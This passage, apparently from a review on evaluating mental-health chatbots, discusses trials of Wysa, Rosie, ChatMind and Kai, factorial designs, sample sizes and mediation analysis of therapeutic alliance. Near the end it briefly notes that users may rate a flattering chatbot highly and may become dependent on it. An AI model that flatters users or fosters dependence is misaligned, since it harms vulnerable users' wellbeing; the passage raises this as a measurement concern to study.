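*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Wysa among people in London referred to Talking Therapies, the NHS programme for anxiety and depression. Both the Wysa and control groups continued to receive their ordinary care. The researchers calculated that they needed 393 people to detect a 2-point difference on the PHQ-9, or 480 to allow for dropout. Approval delays left them four and a half months to recruit before the funding ran out. They screened 2,161 patients, invited 625 and randomised 76, two to Wysa for every one to the control group.

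Twelve weeks later, 46 people remained in the analysis. PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 2.62 points among the 30 with Wysa and by 2.59 points among the 16 without. After adjustment for starting scores, the Wysa group was 0.28 points worse off, with a confidence interval from 2.82 points better to 3.37 points worse. That interval includes the 2-point benefit Meinert and colleagues had set out to detect, so the trial was too small to show whether Wysa worked. They nevertheless describe the result as indicating no impact.

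Meinert and colleagues call the control group a waiting list, but patients in both groups had nearly six NHS therapy sessions on average during the trial, so it compared therapy with Wysa to therapy without it. Patients who already trust a therapist and practise exercises with them may gain little from software that offers more of either. A health service needs this comparison to decide whether to buy a chatbot, but it's a poor way to find out why a chatbot works, because the therapists supply alliance and technique to both groups.

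A larger trial tested Rosie, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers. Norell and colleagues gave half of their 400 participants access to Rosie and enrolled the other half in a book club that sent a children's book every month. Gallagher (2026) reports in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* that the groups hardly differed after a year. PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower with Rosie (interval −1.05 to 0.59) and GAD-7 scores were 0.10 points higher (−0.77 to 0.96).

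This result is much more precise than the one for Wysa, and it makes an average benefit of more than about one PHQ-9 point unlikely for these participants. However, half of them started with a PHQ-9 score of 3 or less, so most had almost no depression to relieve. *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers* also describes an app that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and child development, not one that provides therapy. The null result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that deliver CBT to people who are depressed.

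Norell and colleagues call the book club an active control. It included optional contact with study staff, and they think it may have narrowed the difference between the groups. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a 30-participant pilot with the same control, raises a similar possibility. Sending everyone something controls for the pleasure of taking part in a study, but a picture book contains neither a conversation nor a CBT exercise. When a company says its chatbot was tested against an "active control", an evaluator should ask what the control group received.

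Self-help books are a closer match because they can teach the same material as a chatbot. In an early trial, 83 Chinese university students used either a CBT chatbot called XiaoNan or a book. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Ongoing Psychological Interventions for Emotional Problems* reports that depression fell by 0.83 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, which also rated its alliance 1.85 standard deviations higher. The alliance difference is very large but hard to interpret, since it makes little sense to ask whether a book respects its reader. The chatbot was also interactive, and users praised its empathy but complained that its replies were rigid and repetitive. Any of these features could account for the difference in symptoms.

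### Another chatbot

Comparing two chatbots removes some of these differences. For *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults online and analysed the 147 who completed the first questionnaire. For three weeks, 44 of the 147 used ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards what they want. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and the remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

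On the PHQ-9, both chatbots did better than questionnaires alone, ChatMind by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. The difference between the chatbots was 0.03. It would be easy to conclude that any pleasant conversation works as well as a therapy program, but there are three problems with that conclusion:

- **Size.** With 44 and 60 people, the confidence interval for the difference runs roughly 0.4 standard deviations in each direction, so ChatMind could have been moderately better or moderately worse than ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues had planned this pilot around a very large effect, 1.24 standard deviations.
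- **Content.** ChatGPT may have used techniques too. If somebody tells a general assistant that they are worried, it will often suggest listing the evidence or planning a small step, and solution-focused therapy relies on small steps as well.
- **Alliance.** Nobody asked the participants about it, so ChatGPT's users may have felt closer to their chatbot, or less close, or the same.

The benefit over questionnaires is also uncertain. On a second depression scale, which measures how much depression interferes with people's lives, neither chatbot's advantage was statistically significant (0.25 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.12 for ChatGPT).

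Two older trials compared MYLO, a rule-based program that helps people work through a problem, with ELIZA, the keyword program described earlier. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled them and found depression scores 0.17 standard deviations higher with MYLO. The interval ran from 0.58 lower to 0.91 higher, so either program could be substantially better. MYLO was supposed to have the better method, so the trials at least suggest that a primitive chatbot can be hard to outperform.

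### Pooling the trials

Meta-analyses of chatbots report very different effects, partly because they mix these comparators. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health* (2023) found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations on depression across 15 trials. Newer estimates are mostly smaller. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a November 2026 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. In the same month, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled trials of CBT chatbots. Shao and colleagues looked only at university students and separated the weak comparators from the strong ones. In the table, a minus sign means the chatbot's users ended up with fewer symptoms.

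| Trials pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots, 20 trials (Yesil) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| CBT chatbots, 10 trials for depression and 8 for anxiety | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
| Chatbots against little or no treatment, students (Shao) | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
| MYLO against ELIZA, students (Shao) | 0.17 (−0.58 to 0.91) | 0.19 (−0.56 to 0.94) |

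The last two rows are the most useful to an evaluator because the same reviewers used the same methods for both, and the benefit against little or no treatment disappeared when the control group also had a program to talk to. But the third row is based on three comparisons for depression, including the trial of the chatbot Kai with 995 Israeli students, and the fourth is based on two. MYLO is also a different program from the ones in the third row, so the comparator may not be the only reason for the difference.

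The 20-trial estimate of 0.21 comes to about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is 6. A more cautious method of calculating the interval, designed for small numbers of trials with differing results, gives −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero, so the estimate is fragile. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Still, the interval is much narrower than the one Du and colleagues reported for LLM chatbots in 2025.

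Yesil also reports that generative chatbots engaged people more and seemed more empathic than rule-based ones, but had no advantage in alliance over other conversational programs. If that holds up, a trial that compares an LLM with a scripted chatbot may produce similar alliance in both groups, even if the conversations look very different. An evaluator who wants to know whether alliance matters therefore has to deliberately create a difference in alliance between the groups.

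### A trial that varies manner and exercises separately

The design that can do this is a 2×2 trial. A developer makes four versions of one chatbot by combining a warm or neutral manner with the presence or absence of CBT exercises. The researchers then assign each participant to one version at random. Suppose that after eight weeks the average changes in PHQ-9 scores are as follows (the numbers are invented):

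| | No exercises | CBT exercises | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | −2 | −3 | −2.5 |
| Warm manner | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Average | −2.5 | −4 | |

The main effect of warmth is the average of the two warm versions minus the average of the two neutral ones: −4 − (−2.5) = −1.5 points. The main effect of exercises is also −1.5 points. Each comparison uses all the participants, so one trial can estimate both effects without needing twice as many people.

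Warmth improves scores by 1 point without exercises (−3 instead of −2) and by 2 points with them (−5 instead of −3). The interaction, which is the extra effect of combining warmth and exercises, is the difference between these, −1 point. The main effect of warmth, 1.5 points, is an average that applies to neither situation. A company that already has a CBT chatbot would care more about the 2-point effect of adding warmth to exercises.

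The theories predict different results. If only technique matters, outcomes should be alike in the warm and neutral versions. If the exercises only matter because they come from somebody likeable and credible, they should help little in the neutral versions and more in the warm ones. Bordin's view of tasks also predicts an interaction, if the warm versions do more to link the exercises to the user's own problem.

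The 2 points gained with neither ingredient could come from time passing, filling in questionnaires, or putting worries into words. A fifth group on a waiting list would separate the effect of time from the other two, but it would require more participants and isn't needed to compare alliance and technique.

A 2022 trial listed by Shao and colleagues came close to this design. It gave Chinese college students XiaoE (a CBT chatbot), a general chatbot, or an e-book, and measured alliance in several of these groups. If the e-book had taught XiaoE's exercises, the trial would have filled three of the four cells, with XiaoE providing both ingredients, the general chatbot only conversation, and the e-book only exercises. Without a fourth group that got neither, it still could not have shown whether the two effects simply add up. With the invented numbers, the three groups would improve by 5, 3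 and 3 points. If people who got neither would have improved by 1 point, each ingredient adds 2 points and the effects add up (1 + 2 + 2 = 5). If they would have improved by 2 points, each ingredient adds only 1 point by itself, and combining them adds 1 more.

A recent Japanese trial with four groups included a chatbot that delivers the Unified Protocol (a CBT programme for several emotional disorders at once), a waiting list and a chat-only group. Shao and colleagues pooled only the comparison with the waiting list. The comparison with chat alone would be more informative for separating technique from conversation, and trials that include such a group should report it prominently.

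### How many people it takes

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a main effect of *d* standard deviations, the total number of participants is then

N = 4 × 2.8² / *d*²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5%) and 0.84 (for the 80%). For *d* = 0.2, this gives 4 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 784, or 196 for each version of the chatbot.

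The interaction needs far more people. It is a difference between two differences, so it combines the random error of four small groups instead of two large ones. Its standard error is twice as big, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people:

| What the trial should detect | Size in standard deviations | People needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| A main effect | 0.2 | 784 |
| The main effects in the example (1.5 points) | 0.25 | about 500 |
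| An interaction | 0.2 | about 3,100 |
| The interaction in the example (1 point) | 0.17 | about 4,500 |

The rows for the example assume a standard deviation of 6 points. Most evaluators can't recruit thousands of people, so they should design the trial around the main effects and report the interaction as exploratory. With 784 people, the confidence interval for the interaction would extend about 0.28 standard deviations in each direction. A trial of that size can rule out a very strong interaction but can't detect the one in the example.

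Adjusting for participants' starting PHQ-9 scores lets the trial enroll fewer people. If first and last scores correlate at 0.5, the required number falls by a quarter, from 784 to about 590. The researchers should state in advance that they will make this adjustment.

An effect of 0.2 may be too optimistic for warmth. Even if the 0.22 correlation between alliance and outcomes in recent research on human therapy is entirely causal, the warm versions would have to raise alliance by about 0.9 standard deviations to reduce symptoms by 0.2 through alliance. If they raise it by half a standard deviation, the expected effect on symptoms is only 0.11, and detecting that takes about 2,600 people.

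These samples are large for psychotherapy research, but perhaps not for a company with an app. In Wysa's 2021 survey, 1.8% of invited users ended up in the sample. At that rate, a company would have to invite about 44,000 people to get 784, and 175,000 to get 3,136. Taking part in a trial takes more effort than answering a short survey, so the rate for a trial might be lower unless the company pays participants.

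### Making sure the versions differ as intended

The four versions are harder to build than they sound. Suppose the woman who is losing sleep over her job writes that she was awake until four again. The neutral version with exercises might ask her to write down the thought that kept her awake, then the evidence for and against it. The warm version might say that being up until four sounds exhausting, recall that she had hoped to sleep before Tuesday's meeting, and ask whether it would help to test the worry that kept her up, since she has a decision to make. The warm version proposes the same exercise but connects it to something she cares about.

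In the versions without exercises, the chatbot would only ask what was on the participant's mind, with or without sympathy. Every version has to be polite and respond in the same way to a mention of suicide. The warm versions should also be as free to disagree with the participant as the neutral ones. Otherwise the trial would test agreeableness along with warmth.

If the warm versions only add kind phrases, they will mostly affect the bond. A test of alliance in Bordin's sense also requires them to check what the user wants and whether the plan makes sense to her. That makes the manipulation stronger, but it also changes how the chatbot offers the exercises. The trial report should therefore include the full instructions for each version, so that readers can see what "warm" covered.

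Language models don't always follow such instructions. A model told to avoid exercises may still suggest listing the evidence for and against a thought, because its training data included so much text about CBT, and one told to be neutral may become sympathetic again. Raters can check for this by scoring a random sample of transcripts from all four versions without knowing which version produced each one. Scores on the CBT-specific half of the Cognitive Therapy Scale should be clearly higher for the versions told to set exercises than for those told to avoid them, and about the same for the warm and neutral versions.

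The other check is the WAI-SR. Alliance should be higher in the warm versions from the first week, before symptoms have had much time to change. It may also be higher in the versions with exercises, especially on the task questions, because people may value a chatbot more when it gives them something to do. An evaluator can't prevent this, since good technique may build alliance, but comparing the subscale scores of the four groups should reveal it.

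A pilot is worth running first to check whether the warm version of the chatbot produces a stronger alliance than the neutral one. About 125 people, split between the two versions, are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in alliance. If the pilot finds hardly any difference, the full trial would waste money, because a null result could mean either that alliance doesn't matter or only that the warm chatbot wasn't much warmer.

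The 2025 study of family caregivers that used the Session Rating Scale shows that developers can change alliance ratings by changing a model's instructions. Each of 28 caregivers tried four configurations of an LLM, and those that drew on examples chosen by clinicians got the best ratings for empathy and alliance. The examples probably changed both what the chatbot suggested and how it sounded, so the study doesn't separate their effects. The outcomes were also ratings of the conversation, so it's unclear whether a better-rated chatbot would have relieved more distress over a couple of months.

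Comparisons across trials can't replace an experiment for separating alliance from technique. Huang (2026) pooled trials of chatbots for depression to see how interaction design relates to adherence and symptoms, and concluded that distinct mechanisms may drive engagement and outcomes. That is plausible, but chatbots in different trials also differ in their users, exercises and comparators. Randomly assigning people to versions of one chatbot removes those differences.

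### Equal time and equal expectations

CBT exercises take time, so people who get them may spend longer with the chatbot. Kuta and colleagues asked ChatMind users for three sessions a week of about 10 or 30 minutes, or 50 to 70 minutes in total, but asked ChatGPT users for three conversations of at least 10 minutes. A 2×2 trial should give everyone the same schedule, and the versions without exercises should fill the same time with conversation.

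People will still use the versions differently. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 39% of ChatMind's users completed all their sessions, against 62% of ChatGPT's, although the first group was tracked through the app and the second group reported their own completion. Researchers should record minutes and messages in the same way for every version, but they shouldn't adjust the main result for them. If people talk longer to the warm chatbot because they like it, the extra time is part of how warmth works, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

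Comparing heavy users with light users is no better. In the Rosie trial, more engaged users had GAD-7 scores 1.63 points higher than less engaged ones. Rosie may have made them more anxious, or anxious people may ask more questions. Norell and colleagues point out that they did not randomise engagement. They also paid participants 50 cents per question, up to $45, so the number of questions partly reflects interest in the money.

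A trial also needs to control for participants' expectations. Kuta and colleagues' participants knew which group they were in. Some may have trusted ChatGPT because they had heard of it, and others may have been disappointed not to get the therapy app, particularly since the researchers recruited some of them through another app from ChatMind's parent company. A 2×2 trial can avoid most of this by giving all four versions the same name, icon and description, and the consent form can truthfully say that the study compares several versions of a chatbot.

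Right after the first conversation, the researchers should ask people how convincing the chatbot seems and how much they expect to improve. If the warm versions raise expectations, any benefit of warmth may come partly through hope, another common factor, and partly through alliance. The trial would still show that warmth helps, but it would be wrong to credit the whole benefit to alliance. At the end, it's worth asking people which version they think they had, because a group that guesses it got the "bad" version may have given up on it.

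### Dropout

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropout can undo that. Suppose 100 people use the warm version, everyone stays, and the average improvement is 3 points. Another 100 use the neutral version, and 30 of them don't improve at all and leave, while the other 70 improve by 3 points on average. An analysis of only those who stayed would find no difference, although the average improvement across all 100 neutral-version users was 2.1 points.

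The usual protection against bias from dropout is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the chatbot. Kuta and colleagues chose this as their main analysis when they saw that more people were dropping out of the ChatMind group. But the method still needs outcomes for the people who left, or good grounds for estimating them. So the symptom questionnaires, like the alliance ones, have to reach people who have stopped using the chatbot. A company that collects PHQ-9 scores only inside the app will get no further scores from users who delete it.

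Some trials lose few participants. Heinz and colleagues lost only 7 of 210 over eight weeks. In the Wysa trial, 30 of 76 people (39%) were missing from the final analysis, about twice the share that Meinert and colleagues had allowed for. At that rate, a 2×2 trial would have to start with about 1,300 people to finish with 784. Uneven dropout may be a bigger problem than the extra recruitment, because people will probably abandon the neutral version without exercises first, and its missing scores would affect every comparison in the trial. Researchers should publish how many people left each version and when, and show how the result changes if they assume that the missing people did not improve.

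## Testing whether alliance carried the effect

A trial can show that a chatbot reduced symptoms without showing whether alliance contributed. To find out, researchers usually run a mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here alliance, and a part that doesn't. The calculation is easy, but the result is hard to trust. Randomisation protects against confounding when estimating the chatbot's effect on alliance, but not when estimating alliance's effect on symptoms.

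### How the calculation works

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a new chatbot or an older one. After eight weeks, the new chatbot's users score 1.5 points lower on the PHQ-9, which is the total effect. Everyone has also filled in the WAI-SR.

1. Path *a* is the effect of the treatment on alliance. The new chatbot's users average 3.9 and the old one's 3.5, so *a* is 0.4 points.
2. Path *b* is the relation between alliance and symptoms among people who used the same chatbot. Researchers estimate it with a regression that predicts the final PHQ-9 score from the alliance score and the group together. If people who rate the alliance one point higher end with PHQ-9 scores 1.5 points lower, *b* is −1.5.
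3. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, or 0.4 × −1.5 = −0.6 points. That is 40% of the total effect. The other 0.9 points are the direct effect, which covers everything else about the new chatbot, including its exercises.

The groups were alike at the start, so apart from chance the new chatbot caused the 0.4-point difference in alliance. Path *b* may be confounded, because nobody randomly assigned alliance scores within each group. Two people might use the same chatbot, for example, and one of them finds a job in the second week, sleeps better and feels more positive about everything that month, including the chatbot. She rates the alliance 4.5 and finishes with a PHQ-9 score of 6. The other rates it 3.5 and finishes with 7.5. The job may account for a full point of the 1.5-point difference in PHQ-9 scores, even though the whole difference looks like an effect of alliance.

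If early improvement of this kind inflated *b* throughout the trial, and the true value is −0.5, the indirect effect shrinks to 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2 points, or 13% of the total. The new chatbot's benefit is still 1.5 points, but most of the share the researchers attributed to alliance had another cause.

A larger sample wouldn't correct this mistake. If the standard errors were 0.1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, the confidence interval for the indirect effect would run from about −1.1 to −0.1, or 7% to 73% of the total effect. Adding thousands more people would narrow the interval, but around the wrong number, −0.6.

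Noise in the alliance questionnaire has the opposite effect, making the indirect effect look smaller than it is. If only 80% of the variation in alliance scores reflected real differences, a true *b* of −1.5 would be estimated as about −1.2, and the share would fall from 40% to 32%. So a small indirect effect could be due to a noisy questionnaire or to alliance mattering little.

Evaluators should also report the indirect effect in points rather than as a percentage of the total effect. If the new chatbot improved alliance but its exercises made people worse, the indirect effect might be −0.6 points and the total effect only −0.3. The indirect effect would then be 200% of the total, a figure that isn't useful to a buyer.

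### The Kai trial

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, April 2026) describes the largest chatbot trial to report an alliance pathway. It tested Kai, a chatbot that works inside ordinary messaging apps and mixes free conversation with guided exercises from CBT and other therapies. The researchers randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of Kai (336 people), weekly group therapy with a psychologist (331) or a waiting list (328).

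At the end, Kai's users scored 2.17 points lower on the GAD-7 than the group-therapy students (interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points lower than the waiting-list group. They also scored 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting-list group. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same trial registration, gives the averages behind the anxiety result. It covers 977 students.

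| GAD-7 average | Before | After 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other two groups getting worse. Kai's users improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. Shoshani told HCPLive, in *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, that the trial took place during prolonged stress in Israel, and that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students. Preventing decline during a stressful period is a real benefit, but any mechanism mostly has to explain why Kai's users did not get worse.

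### What the reported links show

The abstract reports that alliance was associated with engagement (β = 0.31) and with symptom improvement (β = −0.58). These are standardised coefficients, so students who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.31 standard deviations more engaged.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) gives −0.58 as the link from engagement to symptoms and −0.18 as the indirect path from alliance through engagement. The arithmetic supports this version (0.31 × −0.58 = −0.18), as does Shoshani's remark to HCPLive that alliance predicted engagement and engagement predicted improvement. Reading −0.58 as the link between alliance and symptoms would overstate that link about threefold. If the outcome were the GAD-7 alone, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 among Kai's users, −0.18 would mean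 a reduction of roughly 0.8 points.

This trial also defines alliance differently from Bordin. According to ReachMD, Kai's users answered 15 items on warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from the Counselor Rating Scale. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), defines alliance in its hypotheses as perceptions of Kai's competence and empathy. Neither includes agreement on goals and tasks, so the score is closer to a measure of bond and credibility.

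Timing is a bigger problem. The ISRCTN entry schedules the ratings of Kai only at three months, alongside the GAD-7 and PHQ-9, while engagement was the number of messages students sent over the whole 12 weeks. Alliance, the supposed cause, was therefore measured after the engagement it is supposed to have produced. A student who wrote to Kai most evenings and found that her anxiety eased would probably then rate Kai as warm, and her rating would be a result of both the habit and the relief.

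Correlations among alliance, engagement and symptoms can't show which way the effect runs. If alliance affects symptoms only through engagement, the correlation between alliance and symptoms equals the alliance-engagement correlation multiplied by the engagement-symptom correlation. The same holds if improvement leads to continued use, which then leads to a warm alliance rating. Simple path models of the two chains will therefore fit the data equally well.

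The trial also gives a reason to doubt that alliance explains Kai's advantage. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai's users rated it about as warm and professional as the group-therapy students rated their therapists. If the ratings were equal, path *a* for Kai against group therapy is about zero, and so is the indirect effect, whatever *b* is. The 2.17-point difference must then have come from something else, such as being able to write to Kai at two in the morning. The waiting list can't be used to test the alliance explanation, because its members had nobody to rate.

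Group therapy is a second awkward case. Its therapists apparently received ratings as good as Kai's, but anxiety rose as much in their groups as it did on the waiting list. Warmth and competence were evidently not enough to lower anxiety in that setting.

Equal alliance scores could hide different alliances, since students may rate a program by a lower standard than a psychologist. But if Kai's true alliance was the weaker one, the result would be even harder for the alliance theory to explain. A better defense of the theory is that alliance may help only when students can act on it. Students can turn to Kai every evening but have to wait until the next week to see their group therapist. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on alliance combined with availability, and the trial didn't vary the two separately.

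According to Reichman University's press release *Therapy at your fingertips*, Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and the university ran the study in collaboration with the company. The registry entry lists no external funding. The companion paper reports that someone with no tie to the company did the random assignment, and that the analysts didn't know which group was which. These safeguards protect the comparison between groups better than they protect the mediation analysis, in which researchers choose the scale, the measure of engagement and the causal paths.

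The researchers had registered the pathway from alliance through engagement to improvement by 12 May 2025, which counts in their favour. Data collection had begun about a month earlier, but no student could yet have finished 12 weeks.

### Loneliness and the number of messages

The companion paper reports no alliance score, but it shows how many other factors could account for one. It examines whether loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment (a tendency to fear rejection or to keep people at a distance) predicted who benefited from Kai.

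Kai beat the waiting list on anxiety by 2.92 points among very lonely students and by 1.14 among the least lonely. The very lonely students also wrote about twice as much (2,490 words a week against 1,217), but both groups were small, with 51 and 71 students. Shoshani and colleagues combined the four relational measures into one factor and found that it predicted engagement (β = 0.41), which in turn predicted lower anxiety (β = −0.44). Once engagement was in the model, the factor's direct link to anxiety fell to almost zero (β = −0.02). They call this full mediation, but note that they ran the analysis after seeing the data and hadn't registered it.

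Engagement may well matter. In a related regression, each extra message was associated with a GAD-7 score roughly 0.0115 points lower. The average student sent 221 messages, so by this estimate a student who sent none would have ended at about 8.9, about 2.5 points above the average Kai user. The waiting list ended at 8.66. We would expect scores this close if the messages caused the improvement, but the 8.9 is an extrapolation, since everyone in the regression used Kai in the first week.

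The total number of messages also depends partly on who kept using Kai. By week 12, only 61% of its users were still active. Students who found it useless presumably stopped writing, and their low counts would then result from not improving.

Events outside the trial could also link message counts to anxiety. Shoshani told The Jerusalem Post that some participants did military reserve service during the study. Reserve duty may leave a student with little time to write to Kai and more reason to be anxious. Randomisation should have spread reservists evenly over the three groups, so they shouldn't bias the main comparison. Within Kai's group, though, they would make low engagement look harmful even if writing more had no effect.

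Loneliness complicates the alliance link in the same way. If lonely students both rate Kai as warmer and write to it more, alliance and engagement will correlate even if neither affects the other. Lonely students in group therapy also had larger reductions in anxiety than less lonely ones. They had no chatbot to write to, so engagement with Kai can't be the whole reason lonely students did better.

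Among Clare's users, the link between alliance and message counts was in the opposite direction. Evaluators who want to treat message counts as a step between alliance and symptoms should therefore first check the direction of this link in the product they are testing.

### Measuring alliance before the change it should explain

The easiest improvement is to ask about alliance earlier. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a Spring Health prototype on 125 adults for two weeks. They collected first impressions after the first conversation, alliance ratings after one week and symptom scores after two weeks. They adjusted for starting severity by predicting each person's final score from the baseline score and using only the difference between the predicted and actual scores.

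Users' depression and anxiety scores both fell by 0.32 standard deviations, but the study had no control group. The researchers, who work for the company, treat the results as exploratory.

The order of measurement is better than in the Kai trial, but the periods still overlap because the PHQ questions cover the previous two weeks, so a score at the end of week 2 includes days before the alliance questionnaire. An evaluator could avoid this by asking about alliance at the end of week 2 and measuring symptoms at the start, at week 2 and at week 8. The evaluator would then predict the week 8 score from alliance, adjusting for both earlier scores. The woman who found a job in her second week would already have a lower PHQ-9 score at week 2, so the adjustment would account for some of her good mood.

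The case for alliance would be weaker if the week 2 alliance score no longer predicted symptoms at week 8 after this adjustment, particularly if early improvement did predict the alliance score. The sample has to be large enough for a null result to be informative. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes about 195 people, and detecting one of 0.1 takes about 780.

Shoshani and colleagues could run a version of this test on their existing data. They collected alliance ratings at 12 weeks, so they could check whether the ratings predict change in symptoms between then and the three-month follow-up. The companion paper has follow-up scores for 213 of Kai's users, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2. However, roughly 35% of each group had dropped out by then, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The average anxiety score among Kai's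 users also barely moved after week 12 (6.31 to 6.18), so there may be little change left to predict.

### Following the same people from week to week

Measuring alliance early doesn't remove stable differences between people. Loneliness may lead some students both to rate Kai highly at week 2 and to improve by week 8. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each person only with herself, as they have done with therapists' patients.

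Suppose a user rates the alliance 3.2, 3.8, 3.4 and 3.6 over four fortnights. Her average is 3.5, so her deviations are −0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. The analysis tests whether her PHQ-9 score tends to be lower than her own average in the fortnight after she rates the alliance above her average. Her loneliness, trusting nature and habit of giving high ratings stay the same throughout, so they can't produce this pattern. Researchers also have to subtract the average trend, because alliance often rises and symptoms often fall during treatment, and the two will correlate even if they are unrelated.

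Factors that change from week to week can still bias the results. For example, a call-up for reserve duty in the fifth week could lower both a student's patience with the chatbot and his mood in the following weeks.

Alliance would look like a poor explanation if people with high average alliance scores improved more, but individuals didn't improve after a fortnight when their own alliance was unusually high. It would also count against alliance if falling symptoms predicted a better alliance later, but a better alliance never predicted falling symptoms. Studies of human therapists and of a meditation app have found influence in both directions, so the same could be true of a chatbot.

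### Changing alliance at random

Researchers can randomise the proposed cause only by randomly assigning people to chatbots likely to produce different alliances, such as the warm and neutral versions in a 2×2 trial. They then know that the difference in alliance came first and that loneliness or reserve duty didn't produce it.

The trial also yields an estimate of *b* without comparing people who rated the same version differently. If the warm version raises alliance by 0.4 points and lowers PHQ-9 scores by 0.6 points, the estimate is −0.6 / 0.4, or −1.5 PHQ-9 points per point of alliance. This instrumental-variable estimate is correct only if warmth affects symptoms solely through alliance. It would be wrong if warmth also affected symptoms by raising hopes or lengthening conversations.

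A trial can count against a common factor even when participants feel differently about the two versions. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a human or an AI gave feedback during internet-based CBT for social anxiety. Participants expected to improve more with a human, but their social anxiety fell almost as much with the AI. Expectations therefore probably had little effect on outcomes in that programme, unless the AI's feedback had some other advantage that made up for the lower expectations.

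The equivalent result for alliance would be a warm version that raised WAI-SR scores by 0.4 points but left symptoms unchanged. If *b* were −1.5, though, the symptom difference should be only 0.6 points, or 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that takes about 3,100 people, so a trial of 300 that found no difference in symptoms would provide almost no evidence about alliance.

Reichman University's trial protocol, *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), describes a planned second experiment comparing Kai with individual counselling. Students in both groups would have one helper to rate, which is fairer than comparing Kai with a group of 20. But the experiment will have only 164 participants across three groups, so it could not detect a difference in alliance much smaller than about half a standard deviation.

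### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Most evaluators will have neither thousands of participants nor weekly data, so they will find only a correlation that some unmeasured cause might explain. They can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong that cause would have to be to produce the correlation.

The Kai numbers allow a rough version. Treat the link of 0.31 between alliance and engagement as a simple correlation, *r*. Suppose a hidden cause correlates *p* with alliance and *q* with engagement. The link that remains after accounting for it is

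(*r* − *pq*) / (1 − *p*²)

The companion paper's combined measure of loneliness, low support and insecure attachment had a 0.41 link with engagement, so it can stand in for *q*. If it correlated 0.3 with alliance ratings (an invented figure), the remaining link between alliance and engagement would be (0.31 − 0.123) / 0.91, or about 0.21, which is a third smaller but clearly above zero. To remove the link, the measure would have to correlate 0.76 with alliance, which is implausibly high for two questionnaires about different things. Loneliness alone probably doesn't explain why students who liked Kai used it more.

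To fully explain the link of −0.58 between engagement and symptoms, a hidden cause would need a correlation of about 0.76 with both. Reserve duty is unlikely to be that strong. But several weaker causes can add up, so evaluators should account for everything they measured before deciding how much an unmeasured cause could explain.

A finding is fragile if a hidden cause no stronger than the ones already measured would erase it. In the worked example, if a hidden cause about as strong as starting PHQ-9 scores could bring *b* from −1.5 to zero, the claim that alliance carried 40% of the effect should not go into a report. If only a cause several times stronger could do so, the claim deserves more weight. However, a sensitivity analysis covers only hidden common causes. It can't detect whether participants improved first and then rated the alliance highly, which is the most likely error when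 alliance scores come from the last day of a trial.

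## Telling a helpful bond from flattery and dependence

Even if alliance accounts for part of a chatbot's effect, a high alliance score doesn't guarantee that the chatbot is helping the user. The user may be rating flattery, and someone who can't get through an evening without the chatbot will probably report a strong bond too. Both could average 4.5 on the WAI-SR's bond questions, as could a user who is recovering well.

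### What flattery does to people

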